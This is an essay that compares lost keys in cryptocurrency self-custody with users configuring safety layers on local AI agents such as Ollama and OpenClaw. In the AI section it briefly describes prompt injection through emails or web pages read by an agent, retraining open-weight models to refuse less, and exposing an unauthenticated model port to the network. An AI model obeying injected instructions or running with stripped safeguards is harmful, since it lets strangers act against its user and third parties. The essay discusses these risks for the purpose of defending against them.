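# What self-custody failures in cryptocurrency predict about user-managed AI safety settings

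## What are self-custody and user-managed AI safety settings?

Self-custody means holding the private keys to one's own cryptocurrency, with no company able to restore access or reverse a payment. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is digital money recorded in a public ledger, copies of which are kept by a worldwide network of computers. A private key is the secret number needed to spend from one address in the ledger. People who would rather not look after their own keys can use a custodial service, which is an exchange or other company that holds the keys for them.

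Local AI is a model or agent program that runs on the user's own machine, or that the user administers from it. An agent uses a model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, as well as to write text. A local agent may still call a remote model. A safety setting is any choice the user can make that changes what the system can access, do or refuse. A company makes most of these choices for a chatbot on its website and can change them quickly, but on a home machine whoever installed the software makes many of them.

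People have kept their own cryptocurrency keys since 2009, and some have lost a lot of money doing so. People have used local AI agents for much less time. The record of self-custody might therefore help predict how well users will manage their agents' safety settings, if the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter.

### Keys, seed phrases and signed payments

Suppose Marta wants to keep some bitcoin on her phone, so she installs a wallet app. The name is a little misleading. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a wallet stores keys, not coins.

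When a user first opens a self-custody wallet app, it generates the secret it uses to derive the wallet's keys. *BIP 39* (Palatinus, Rusnak and colleagues, 2013) sets out the usual procedure. For a 12-word phrase, the software draws 128 random bits. It computes a hash of those bits (a short digital fingerprint) and adds the first 4 bits of the hash to the end as a checksum, making 132 bits. It then splits these into 12 groups of 11. Each group encodes a number from 0 to 2,047, which picks one word from a fixed list of 2,048. A 24-word phrase works the same way, with 256 random bits and an 8-bit checksum.

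Marta's seed phrase is the 12 or 24 words from which software can rebuild all of her wallet's keys. The app shows her the words and asks her to write them down. It runs them through a hashing function 2,048 times to get a 512-bit seed, then uses the seed to derive a tree of private keys, one for each address she will use. Swambo (2022) notes in the doctoral thesis *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* that a single phrase backs up the entire tree. Anyone who reads Marta's piece of paper can therefore take everything in the wallet.

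To receive money, Marta needs an address. Her wallet computes a public key from her private key, and an address from the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the address, so she can give the address to anyone. When she pays a shop, her wallet writes a transaction that states which coins to spend, how much to send and where. It uses the private key to create a digital signature for the transaction, then broadcasts the transaction and signature. Other computers check the signature against the public key without seeing the private key, and they check nothing else about who is paying. A thief with a copy of the key can therefore produce valid signatures. River's *Navigating Bitcoin Storage*, a guide from a Bitcoin exchange, warns that the owner cannot undo the damage because transactions are irreversible.

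### Losing the phone

A year later Marta leaves her phone on a train. If she still has the paper, she can easily regain access to her coins without anyone's permission. She buys another phone, installs a compatible wallet and types the words in order. The software repeats the original computation, produces the same keys and shows the same balance, because the coins never moved.

Marta's old phone still contains working keys, because a private key cannot be changed once it is created. If someone who finds the phone might get past the lock screen, she should send her coins to a new wallet with a new seed phrase, a step that is easy to miss. *SoK*, a review of key recovery (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), separates methods that restore the old secret from methods that restore control another way, such as an account whose rules let the owner swap in a new key. Typing in a seed phrase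 only restores the old secret, so every existing copy stays valid.

If Marta never wrote the words down, or threw the paper out when she moved house, her coins remain in the public ledger but nobody can spend them. Guessing the phrase would mean searching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The company that made the app has no copy of the phrase, and no office can restore her access, even if she proves her identity with her passport.

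Forgetting a password does less harm with a custodial account than with self-custody. Blockchain.com offers both under one login, and its help page *Understanding Your Trading Wallet* shows the difference. A customer who forgets the password to the custodial account requests a reset, follows a link in an email, and may have to prove their identity again. The company can restore access because it holds the keys, and the password only opens an account on its computers. The same reset does not restore access to the customer's self-custody wallet. Instead, the company creates a new wallet with a new phrase and links it to the account. The old wallet opens only with its original phrase, or with its original ID and password, so a customer who has lost both the phrase and the password has lost the money in it.

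A customer who relies on a custodian may still lose access through no fault of their own if the custodian is hacked, closes or goes bankrupt. One arrangement between self-custody and relying on a custodian is what River describes as collaborative custody. The wallet has three keys, and spending requires any two of them. The user keeps two and a company keeps the third as a spare.

### The settings around a local model and agent

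Joel has a laptop with 16 GB of memory and wants an assistant that does not send his documents to a company. He installs Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's machine, and downloads gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run or alter it. Joel then adds OpenClaw, an agent he can message from WhatsApp or Telegram, which can run commands, read and write files, and send messages for him. He has now encountered seven layers of safety settings, whether or not he noticed them.

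**Refusals trained into the model.** OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training the models to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. This training comes with the download, but people can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less and share the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties do not automatically carry over to derived versions. Even compressing a model to fit a smaller machine may alter its safety behaviour, according to *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a proposal for safeguards around small models. So when Joel picks one file from a list of similar names, he is choosing a safety setting, though nothing on the screen labels it as one.

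**The system prompt** is a block of text that the model receives before the conversation, with instructions on how to behave. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system message above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and all of these above text returned by a tool. The company controls the top level on a hosted service, but Joel can write every level himself on his laptop. The prompt has limited force no matter who writes it. *Security*, the OpenClaw agent's own guide, calls such instructions "soft guidance" and places hard enforcement outside the model.

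A **content filter** is a separate program, often a second model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything in a forbidden category. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that lets the operator choose the unsafe categories and the sensitivity threshold for each request. Companies build such protections into their hosted products, but OpenAI warns that developers and businesses using gpt-oss will in some contexts have to add their own.

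**Permission prompts and standing rules.** A permission prompt is a request that the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. A standing rule is set in advance and allows a whole class of actions, blocks it, or requires the agent to ask first. In OpenClaw, Joel can forbid shell commands, allow only those on a list, or allow them all, and he can choose separately when the agent must ask. He can also restrict who may talk to the agent, so that a stranger who writes to it gets a pairing code and no answer until Joel approves. An email or web page that the agent reads for Joel can still contain a stranger's instructions to the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

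A **sandbox** is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can touch. If Joel's tax folder is outside the sandbox, an agent confined to the sandbox cannot read it, even if the model disobeys instructions or Joel clicks "approve" without paying attention. OpenClaw treats approvals as a guard on what the operator intends, and recommends sandboxing and separate machines for anyone who needs a strong boundary.

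**Network exposure and login.** By default, Ollama accepts connections only on the loopback address (127.0.0.1), which only programs on the same machine can reach. Joel would like to use his model from his phone, and he can make that possible by changing one variable. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, explains that this change turns an unauthenticated local service into an unauthenticated network one. The service had no password because only programs on the laptop could reach it, and opening it to other machines doesn't add one.

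**Updates.** Joel's programs will need new versions as people find flaws in them. His model is a file on his disk. OpenAI can publish a better one, but it says that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) likewise calls the release of open weights irreversible. OpenClaw includes an audit command that looks for risky settings and can repair a narrow set of them. OpenClaw recommends the command for checking whether an installation has drifted from its defaults over time, but Joel has to know about it and run it.

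| Layer | Who sets it at the start | What is left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model's developer | Which model and version to run; whether to retrain it |
| System prompt | Tool's maker, sometimes with text from the model's developer | Editing, replacing or deleting it |
| Content filter | Filter's maker supplies categories and thresholds | Whether to have one, and how strict |
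| Permission prompts and standing rules | Tool's maker | Every rule, and the answer to every prompt |
| Sandbox | Tool's maker builds or supports it | Turning it on or off; what to let inside |
| Network exposure and login | Tool's maker | The address, the password, the firewall |
| Updates | Developer and tool's maker publish them | Installing them |

The right-hand column is long because Joel does jobs that organisations usually divide. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in AI applications, distinguishes providers, who supply and align the model; integrators, who add prompts and tools; deployers, who set policy; and overseers, who review the whole. It lists end users among the people who rely on the system and can complain about it, but assigns them no layer of responsibility. Joel is integrator, deployer and end user at once, and has no overseer. In *Beyond Training*,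 a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, Ansari (2026) notes that regulators face a related problem, because controls that depend on a platform become less effective when the model runs on consumer hardware.

### A comparison to test

Marta and Joel are each looking after something a company could have looked after for them. The resemblance is suggestive but proves little. A narrower and more useful claim is that whatever makes wallet owners fail should make local AI users fail in similar ways. If so, mistakes should cluster at the steps that software leaves to the user, and the default (the setting that applies when the user does nothing) should decide a large share of outcomes. The claim would be doubtful if AI users mostly noticed their errors in time, or if those who ran with loose settings mostly had good reasons and understood the risk.

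There is good reason to expect the pattern to carry over, because safety is a secondary task in both cases. Marta wanted to hold some bitcoin and Joel wanted help with his documents, and the seed phrase and the sandbox were obstacles to those goals. Swambo cites earlier research on human weaknesses in security procedures, which recommends that designers build security into the main task for this reason.

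Mistakes also give no warning. A wallet with no backup works normally until the phone is gone. A miscopied phrase may even pass the checksum. Palatinus and colleagues put the miss rate at 1 in 256, which corresponds to the 8-bit checksum of a 24-word phrase. A 12-word phrase has a 4-bit checksum, which would miss 1 random error in 16. Owners can add a passphrase to the words, but every passphrase produces a valid wallet, so a misremembered one opens an empty wallet without an error message. River advises new owners to start by sending a small test payment and restoring the wallet from the phrase, which can reveal mistakes early. Joel's exposed port is even harder to recognize as a mistake, because his phone now connects and the change seems to have worked.

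People who use the same product vary widely in expertise. River encourages everyone to consider self-custody but thinks that much of the world is not ready for the responsibility. OpenClaw's guide covers file permissions and reverse proxies, and it advises against giving tools to an agent that runs on a small model. Joel has built that combination and may never read the advice. Neither of them has an operator who can notice something odd, freeze the account or push out an emergency fix.

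The differences are at least as important, and they do not all support the same conclusion. A lost key harms mainly its owner. An agent that can write to anyone in Joel's contacts can harm people who never chose to run it, and so can a stranger who uses the agent to take over his computer. "It was his own risk" is a fair answer to some of Marta's losses but a poor answer to harm done to other people. Joel may also have less reason to be careful, since others would bear part of the harm.

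However, he can often correct a setting. He can close the port or remove the agent's access to a folder, while Marta cannot recreate a phrase that no longer exists anywhere. But correcting the setting does not undo what has already happened, such as a document leaking.

Hardly anyone wants to lose a seed phrase, but some AI users loosen safety settings on purpose because refusals obstruct legitimate work, because the prompts are tiresome, or because they want the model to do something harmful. This makes failures harder to count, since a scan of a user's machine would not show whether a loose setting was an oversight or a deliberate choice.

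Finally, self-custody involves protecting one secret, while user-managed AI safety involves many settings. Marta only has to write the words down, keep them safe and show them to nobody. Joel's settings depend on one another, as the network address and the missing password did. Having more settings gives him more chances to make a mistake, but it may also give him more ways to limit the harm. A sandbox can contain the damage from a careless approval, but a simple wallet has no similar protection against a lost phrase.

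## How much cryptocurrency have people lost by holding their own keys?

Lost coins are hard to count because losing a coin leaves no trace on the public ledger. If someone loses both their phone and their seed phrase, their coins look exactly like those of a person who keeps the phrase in a safe and plans to sell in twenty years. Unchained (2018), a company that lends money against bitcoin, makes this point in a study of old coins and notes that many coins that haven't moved for years have owners who could still spend them.

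Nobody can count the lost coins, but most published estimates fall between 1.6 million and 3.8 million bitcoin, out of about 19.9 million that existed in August 2025. Surveys of holders suggest that about one in ten has lost a key or permanently lost access to some coins. These figures show that the problem is large, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people lose more by holding their own keys than by trusting a company with them.

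### How analysts turn dormancy into an estimate

The ledger shows when each coin last moved, and analysts use that to estimate losses. Unchained studied the 2017 rally, when the price of a bitcoin rose to $19,000 and owners had a strong incentive to sell. Many coins that had been still for three to five years moved during the rally, but those that had been still for longer barely moved. Unchained concluded that people still controlled much of the first group and had lost most of the second. It estimated that the change from mostly controlled to mostly lost came between 45 and 51 months. Counting all coins unmoved for longer than that as lost gave an upper figure of 3.8 million, and counting only those unmoved for more than five years gave 3 million.

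Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for clients such as tax agencies and police, used more information. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) describes how the firm sorted coins by age and activity, then assumed a loss rate for each group. For coins that had moved within the past year, it assumed 2%, based on losses people had reported online. The rate for long-term holders was harder to estimate, but a split in the ledger that summer, which created a second currency called Bitcoin Cash, helped. The split gave owners of long-inactive wallets a reason to make a transaction, and those who did showed that they still had their keys. Using a 30% loss rate for long-term holders, the firm estimated that 2.77 million bitcoins had been lost in total. Its high estimate was 3.79 million.

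Both totals include about a million coins that belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, who has been silent since 2011. Nobody knows whether Satoshi lost the keys, died or chose not to spend them.

In 2020 Chainalysis used a blunter rule, labelling every bitcoin that had not moved for five years as lost, according to The Block's *Less than 20% of the current supply of bitcoin*. That was 20% of the 18.6 million coins then in existence, or about 3.7 million. The wallet maker Ledger reports lower estimates from 2025, when research by companies such as Chainalysis and River put losses at about 1.5 to 2 million coins.

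River's own estimate is 1.57 million lost bitcoin. According to the news site CryptoSlate, River assigns each coin a probability of loss based on how long it has been dormant. Coins dormant for more than ten years make up most of the total, and those dormant for less time get much lower probabilities. River excludes Satoshi's coins.

### One age band, with numbers

River's totals limit the probability of loss it can have assigned to the oldest coins, those that nobody has moved for at least ten years. Fidelity Digital Assets, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment company, counted nearly 3.4 million of them in June 2025. If River's (2025) breakdown of bitcoin ownership is right, about 968,000 of these are Satoshi's, which leaves roughly 2.43 million belonging to other people. In August 2025, River estimated in the same breakdown that 1.58 million coins of all ages were lost. So even if River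 assumed that people lost none of the younger coins, its average probability for the oldest ones could not have been higher than 1.58 ÷ 2.43, or about 65%.

If the probability for this band were 50%, a round number chosen only for illustration, the band would contribute about 1.2 million lost coins. River dates 98% of all losses to before 2020, so coins that last moved after that can add only about 30,000. The remaining 330,000 or so would have to come from coins that have not moved for roughly five to ten years. River says that more than 6 million coins have not moved for five years, and subtracting the 3.4 million oldest leaves at least 2.6 million in this middle band. The average probability of loss in the middle band would be at most about 13%.

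Chainalysis's 2020 rule counts every bitcoin that has not moved for at least five years as lost. Applied to River's 2025 figures, the rule would count more than 6 million coins as lost, almost a third of all the bitcoin in existence. The rule looked reasonable in 2020, when a coin that had been still for five years had last moved in 2015 or earlier. It has become less reliable because a growing number of people have bought bitcoin as savings and left it alone.

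| Estimate | Lost coins | Satoshi's coins | Other people's dormant coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis 2017, low | 2.77 million | Counted as lost | 30% of long-term holders' coins |
| Chainalysis 2017, high | 3.79 million | Counted as lost | A larger share of long-term holders' coins |
| Unchained 2018 | 3 to 3.8 million | Counted as lost | All coins above a cut-off of about four to five years |
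| Chainalysis 2020 | 3.7 million | Counted as lost | All coins still for five years |
| River 2025 | 1.58 million | Listed separately | A probability that rises with dormancy |

Satoshi's coins therefore account for a little under half of the gap between 3.7 million and 1.6 million. Most of the rest depends on whether a coin that hasn't moved for five years counts as a whole lost coin or a fraction of one. Without the million Satoshi coins, Chainalysis's low estimate from 2017 is about 1.8 million, which is fairly close to River's figure, so the two firms disagree less about ordinary owners' losses than about the headline totals.

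Some evidence suggests that the higher totals overstate the losses. Roberts (2024), in *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up*, reports that hundreds of thousands of supposedly lost coins have since moved. In April 2024, for instance, the owner of a wallet that had been dormant for almost 14 years sent $50 million in bitcoin to an exchange. By then, Chainalysis counted about 1.8 million coins that had been idle for a decade, excluding Satoshi's. River also lowered its estimate, from 3 to 4 million in its newsletter *How Much Bitcoin Is Gone Forever?* to 1.57 million in the text of its explainer *What happens to lost bitcoin?*, though the explainer's closing list of key points gives "nearly 4 million".

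River's figure is the more believable of the two for ordinary owners, but it still rests on judgement, because analysts can rule out a loss when a coin moves but can never confirm one. Glassnode, a firm that analyses the ledger, therefore publishes several estimates. The lowest count only coins with strong evidence of loss, such as mining rewards untouched since Bitcoin's first years. The highest count all long-dormant coins, including some whose owners are choosing to hold them.

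### Early coins and today's prices

The 1.57 million coins that River counts as lost would be worth about $168 billion at $107,000 each, the price Fidelity used in June 2025. Most people who lost coins lost far less at the prices of the time. Unchained points out that a bitcoin cost less than a dollar until the first big rally in 2011. Miners, who created new coins by running software that helped to maintain the ledger, earned 50 coins for each successful block. A miner who wiped an old laptop in 2010 might have thrown away less than $50 for each block they had mined.

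These early coins dominate the totals. Unchained found that 1.9 million of the first miners' coins had still not moved by 2018. At a dollar each, they would have been worth less than $2 million. Satoshi may own half of them. A large part of every high estimate therefore depends on what one person did with some keys about fifteen years ago, which is a poor basis for predicting what Marta will do with hers.

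The early owners also had worse tools. River explains that before modern wallets, each new address came with its own private key, so people had to keep many backups, and losing a key meant losing the coins attached to it. The seed phrase didn't arrive until 2013. Some of the early losses therefore reflect software that hardly anybody uses now.

Roberts and Rapp expected people to lose coins more slowly in future because owners would look after something valuable. That is plausible for large holdings, but half of current owners in the SEC's survey, which the next part describes, held $1,000 or less. Someone with $80 in a wallet app may be no more careful than a miner was in 2010. Such small losses would barely change a total measured in coins. If a thousand people each lost $80, the total would rise by less than one bitcoin at Fidelity's price.

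### What holders report

Surveys count people instead of coins, and they can include losses too recent or too small for the ledger methods to detect. Their main weakness is that they rely on holders knowing about their losses. A holder with a miscopied seed phrase, for example, would report no problem until she tried to use it.

The best sample comes from the SEC. In *Experiences with Crypto Assets in the U.S. Population*, Carman, Chin and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 5,550 US adults in July 2025, drawn from a randomly recruited, nationally representative panel. They found that 9.2% of adults owned crypto assets, including funds that track the price, and another 5.9% had owned some in the past. About 10% of these current and past owners said they had lost a private key.

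Far fewer people hold their own keys than own cryptocurrency. Among people who had traded cryptocurrency in the past year, 23.9% said they had held their own keys or wallet during that time. When Carman and colleagues added current owners who had not traded, the share fell to 20.4%. Another 18.0% did not know whether they had.

Although 10% lost a key and 20% hold their own, these figures do not show that half of all self-custody users lose their keys, because the question about lost keys covers a person's whole history and the question about wallets covers one year. People who held their own keys in 2018 and later moved to an exchange could appear in the first figure and not in the second. Losing a key also doesn't always mean losing money, since an owner with a seed phrase can rebuild it. Some respondents may also have been thinking of a password, as current owners correctly answered an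 average of only 1.9 of four basic questions about crypto assets.

A commercial survey, Oobit's *Lost or Locked Out*, covers permanent loss more directly. It sampled 1,000 Americans who currently hold cryptocurrency or digital collectibles, recruited through an online panel. Oobit sells a payment card and an app that connect to users' wallets, so it has an interest in the subject. The survey found that 35% of respondents had at some time lost access to a wallet or account, and that 31% of those, or about 11% of all respondents, had never recovered their assets.

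This 11% covers both wallets that people hold themselves and accounts at companies, so it is not a loss rate for self-custody. Of the lost-access cases, 49% involved self-custody, 36% an exchange and 10% both, while 5% of respondents were unsure. According to the press release that Agility PR carried, 33% blamed a forgotten password, 21% a lost recovery phrase, and 20% the loss of a second login factor such as a code from a phone. An exchange can usually help with a forgotten password or a lost second factor, while a lost recovery phrase is mainly a problem of self-custody.

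In Oobit's survey, about 21% of all respondents had lost access to a self-custody wallet and about 16% to an exchange account, with people who had lost access to both counted in each figure. At the time of the survey, 55% held coins on an exchange, which gives roughly 29 incidents per 100 exchange users. For self-custody, the rate is between 23 and 34 per 100 users, depending on how many people with a mobile wallet also had a hardware or browser wallet. The exchange figure falls within that range, so people may lose access to both kinds about equally often. The difference may be in how many regain access, but the survey can't be used to check this because Oobit does not report recovery separately for each kind.

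The 11% could be wrong in either direction. The survey covered only current holders, so it missed anyone who lost everything and gave up on cryptocurrency, which would make the figure too low. Members of an online panel may also differ from other owners, and it is hard to say whether that raises or lowers the figure. Oobit's write-up also contradicts itself. In the summary, 34% of people who had been locked out found crypto easier to recover than a bank account, but in the detailed results only 12% did.

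Still, other surveys point to losses on a similar scale. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Krombholz et al., 2016) found that 22% of 990 bitcoin users had lost money through security breaches or their own errors. That category is broader than permanent lockout, so the number would probably be higher.

Only 15% of people in Oobit's survey had ever tested whether their recovery process worked. Among those who had permanently lost coins, 30% had not known beforehand that the loss could be permanent. After being locked out, 40% improved their backups or security, but 24% made no meaningful change. These responses to being locked out may matter more than the headline figure for a comparison with local AI, because they suggest that some users take more care after a painful failure but many others do not.

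### Theft from people who hold their own keys

A thief who copies Marta's seed phrase will probably move her coins within minutes. The coins then look like any others in circulation, so a search for dormant coins will miss them. Roberts and Rapp note that Chainalysis left stolen coins out of its total because somebody still controls them. The estimates of 1.6 million and 3.7 million therefore cover only lost access, and the total loss from self-custody must be higher.

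River argues that most users have more to fear from their own mistakes than from thieves, and cites hundreds of documented thefts of keys. The SEC survey suggests that the two risks are closer in size. Carman and colleagues found that 6.0% of current owners and 7.2% of past owners had sent assets to someone who stole them, and that 6.0% of current owners and 4.5% of past owners said their account or wallet had been hacked. About 10% had lost a key. The groups may overlap, and the theft questions do not separate self-custody from company accounts, so we cannot tell from the survey how much of this theft a custodian would have prevented. A custodian can do little to help a customer who willingly sends coins to a fraudster, although a delay or a withdrawal limit might sometimes give the customer time to think.

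### What exchanges have lost

People who give their keys to a company face different failures. River estimates that exchanges have lost about 1.2 million bitcoin, according to CryptoSlate. River's later guide gives a combined total of more than 3 million for exchanges and lost keys, which would imply at least 1.4 million for exchanges. River considers its exchange figures low because they include only losses large enough to end in lawsuits or bankruptcy.

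Mt. Gox was the largest bitcoin exchange when it collapsed in 2014. *I just have faith in my wallet to not mismanage my crypto* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount stolen at about $480 million. FTX, which had more than five million users, failed in November 2022 after it emerged that the company had diverted customers' money to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled. The loss was about $8.9 billion, and Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison. In 2025 a security breach at the exchange Bybit cost another $1.5 billion.

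River finds that hacks were the most common cause of failure before 2020, partly because exchanges kept keys on machines connected to the internet. In 2022 the main causes were insolvency and theft by insiders, which cost investors about 158,000 bitcoin, worth more than $2.6 billion. Customers sometimes got part or all of their money back, usually years later, and River's figures do not subtract these repayments. A failed company has this advantage over a lost seed phrase because a bankrupt exchange may still have assets that a court can share out.

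Liu and colleagues studied how people responded to the collapse of FTX by interviewing 22 US wallet users who knew about it and then surveying 430 people. Trust in exchanges fell and trust in self-custody rose slightly, but most people whose own exchange carried similar risks, because it did not file financial statements with the SEC, left their coins there. Some interviewees said they held too little for a transfer to be worth the effort. Those who did act often moved everything into an ordinary bank, particularly if they had never used self-custody.

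Many did not know whether they or a company held their keys. Only 35.3% of those surveyed knew that a centralised exchange holds the private keys. Of the 22 interviewees, seven misclassified at least one of their own wallets, and only three could say who holds the keys in both kinds. In the survey, 16.9% said they stayed put because they trusted their self-custody wallets, when they were using a company's. They wrongly thought they were protected from another collapse like FTX's.

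This confusion also weakens the other surveys. Oobit's finding that 49% of lost-access cases involved self-custody depends on respondents knowing whether they held their own keys. The SEC's 20.4% figure has the same problem, though Carman and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer.

### Is there a loss rate for each kind of custody?

There is no reliable comparison of loss rates between self-custody and exchanges, either per coin or per user. River's figure of 1.57 million coins lost by individuals is higher than the 1.2 million lost by exchanges, but this doesn't show that companies are safer, because the first number leaves out theft and the second consists largely of it. The exchange total can also include the same coin more than once, since a thief can sell it and a later owner can deposit it with another exchange that fails, whereas a coin whose only key is gone can't be lost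 again.

The totals also don't account for how many coins were held in each kind of custody, or for how long. A fair rate would divide losses by coin-years, where one coin-year is one coin held for one year. More than half of all bitcoin was mined before exchanges were widely used, according to River, and owners still hold most of the circulating supply themselves. If exchanges lost 1.2 million coins while holding a much smaller share, their loss rate could easily be higher than that of self-custody. Calculating the rates would require a record of how many coins were in each kind of custody every year since 2009.

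The dormancy method understates recent losses, which makes self-custody look safer in recent years than it was. River's figures imply that people have lost access to only about 30,000 coins since 2020, while exchanges lost 158,000 in 2022 alone. But if Marta lost her phrase in 2023, her coins had been still for only two years by 2025, and the method would have given them a very small probability of being lost. Her loss would count for more with each year the coins stayed still. Better habits may help explain why River places 98% of losses before 2020, but this delay must explain some of it.

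The best available per-user estimates are that roughly a tenth of US owners report having lost a key and, in a weaker sample, roughly a tenth report losing access for good. Neither figure covers only people who hold their own keys, so cryptocurrency provides no failure rate to apply to Joel's local AI settings. The evidence better supports the claim that a noticeable number of ordinary people fail when a product leaves them to manage its security, and that many of them misunderstand which parts they are managing.

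The totals also don't show how many people lose money at once. A lost seed phrase usually hurts one household, and these losses can happen at different times, whereas FTX failed all of its customers in the same week. Local AI could fail in both ways. Joel can misconfigure his own agent, but a bad default would affect everyone who installed the program and never changed it.

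## Why do wallet users make costly mistakes?

The reasons people lose coins may apply to Joel's laptop better than any loss rate does. People lose coins mainly because a bad backup looks just like a good one, many misunderstand what a wallet holds, and they have to approve requests they can't read. Ignorance of the danger is not the main reason. In a survey by the exchange Kraken, owners feared their own errors more than hackers, according to the DL News article *Kraken*, though an exchange benefits when nervous owners let a company hold their coins. Experience helps people avoid these mistakes, but less than one might expect.

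### An email test from 1999

Wallet researchers often return to *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), an experiment that tested PGP 5.0, a program that encrypts and signs email. PGP gives each person a private key to guard and a public key to hand out, much as Bitcoin does. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary software, so they could not blame a failure on sloppy design alone.

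The twelve participants used email regularly but could not explain how public and private keys differ. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary, encrypted and signed, to five colleagues. They had 90 minutes and could consult the manuals or email questions to the colleagues, all played by the experimenter.

Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those seemed to think PGP had encrypted it automatically. Most of the others misunderstood the keys. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt anything, seven used only their own public key, so their colleagues could not read the message. Another generated a new pair of keys for each colleague. One participant forgot her pass phrase during the session.

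Whitten and Tygar's sample of twelve people was too small to give a failure rate, and they were looking for severe problems, not measuring how common they are. But the problem persisted with better software. *Bits Under the Mattress* (Abramova, Beznosov and colleagues, 2021) cites a later test of a newer PGP tool in which only one of ten pairs of users could exchange encrypted email.

Whitten and Tygar blamed five features of security work. People sit down to send email, so they put off learning about security or assume it is working. Access rules are abstract, which suits programmers better than most people. Software gives poor feedback because only the user knows which configuration they want. A secret that was exposed for a minute may already have been copied, so fixing the mistake afterwards may not help. One weak point can undo everything else, so users can't safely learn by trying things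 out, the way they can with a word processor. People sent all three of the unencrypted emails while exploring the program.

PGP also handled backups badly. It reminded people to back up their keys only when they closed the key manager, and it suggested saving the copy in PGP's own main folder. Whitten and Tygar expected most users to click "OK", which would leave both copies vulnerable to the same disk failure.

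### Backups that nobody has tried to restore

Early Bitcoin software had a subtler version of this problem, because a good backup could go out of date. *A First Look at the Usability of Bitcoin Key Management* (Eskandari, Barrera and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2015) examined six wallet programs that each stored keys differently. It used a cognitive walkthrough, in which experts go through a program step by step and try to think like a novice. No ordinary users took part, so the study can show where a program's design could lead to mistakes but not how many people make them.

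The standard Bitcoin program of the time created keys in batches of 100. Suppose Marta had one coin worth 1 bitcoin and paid a shop 0.1. Bitcoin software has to spend a coin whole, so the program would send 0.1 to the shop and return 0.9 to Marta as change, at a new address with the next unused key. A backup she made that morning would contain the next 100 unused keys. Once those ran out, her change would go to a key that was not in the backup. If her disk then failed, she could restore the backup without any error message and find that she could not spend most of her money. To avoid this, she would have had to keep making new backups.

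A seed phrase backs up every key the wallet will ever derive, but owners still have to write it down correctly, keep it and find it later.

Many losses result from a missing or bad backup. *Don't Lose Your Coin! Investigating Security Practices of Cryptocurrency Users* (Fröhlich, Gutjahr and Alt, 2020) lists the causes of losses that bitcoin users reported in the 2016 survey *The Other Side of the Coin*: 43.2% of the incidents were the user's own fault, 26.5% involved a hardware failure, 24.4% a software failure and 18% a security breach. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some incidents had more than one cause. Users lose coins to a broken disk only if they have no working backup, so backup failures probably also explain many of the hardware losses.

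Many people in that survey also didn't use all of their wallet's protections. About 46% kept at least some of their coins in a web-hosted wallet, and about half of those people used no other kind. Web wallet users knew less about Bitcoin and were less likely to have a backup. Going without a backup was less risky if the hosting company held the keys and could restore access.

Fröhlich, Gutjahr and Alt interviewed ten cryptocurrency users, mostly in Germany, in September 2019, and read posts in online forums. One forum user had written a seed phrase on paper, hidden it and forgotten where. The interviewees who managed their own keys tried to avoid this by keeping several copies. One kept copies in a bank deposit box and a metal box, and an encrypted copy on his laptop. Another interviewee cut his phrase in two and put the halves in separate fireproof safes.

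These two strategies have opposite effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over ten years there is a 5% chance of losing whatever is in any one hiding place and a 1% chance that a thief finds it. With two full copies, the chance of losing both is only 0.25%, but the chance that a thief finds at least one is about 2%. With two halves, the chance that a thief finds both is only 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least one half, and therefore the coins, is almost 10%. Splitting therefore roughly doubles the risk of losing access compared with keeping one full copy, even though an owner with two safes may feel better protected.

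The example assumes that hiding places fail independently, but an owner who forgets the scheme can lose every copy at once. CoinCover's *Self-backup in the wild* (2026) describes several schemes that depend on memory in this way. The research firm GAIN interviewed eight wallet users for it in December 2025, four in the UK and four in the US. CoinCover paid for the work and sells recovery services, so it has a reason to make home-made backups look fragile. Eight interviews are also too few to show how common any habit is.

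Still, the habits are believable. Most of the eight had written the phrase on paper and hidden it in places only they knew. One hid parts of a phrase around the house. Another kept phrases mixed with decoys in unencrypted computer notes, knew this was insecure, and relied on memory to interpret the notes. A third had repeatedly lost access to early wallets and started new ones, which was bearable because the balances were small. That person now keeps the phrase on paper at home.

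Oobit's survey found that few owners test their recovery scheme before they need it, and fear may be part of the reason. One of Fröhlich, Gutjahr and Alt's interviewees felt under pressure whenever he handled his recovery words, because he had nobody to call and no way to reset anything if he made a mistake. A proper test means typing the words into a device, and someone that nervous may avoid it. Designers have proposed many other ways to recover keys, but Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found no user study for some of the methods they reviewed, including one for backing up a seed phrase in parts.

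### What people think a wallet holds

Some mistakes are sensible actions based on a wrong idea of how the system works. Eskandari and colleagues give the example of a wallet file that the owner locks with a password. The password only decrypts the file, which contains the keys, but to anyone used to online banking it seems to give access to the money from any device. An owner who remembers the password but loses the only computer with the file on it has lost the coins.

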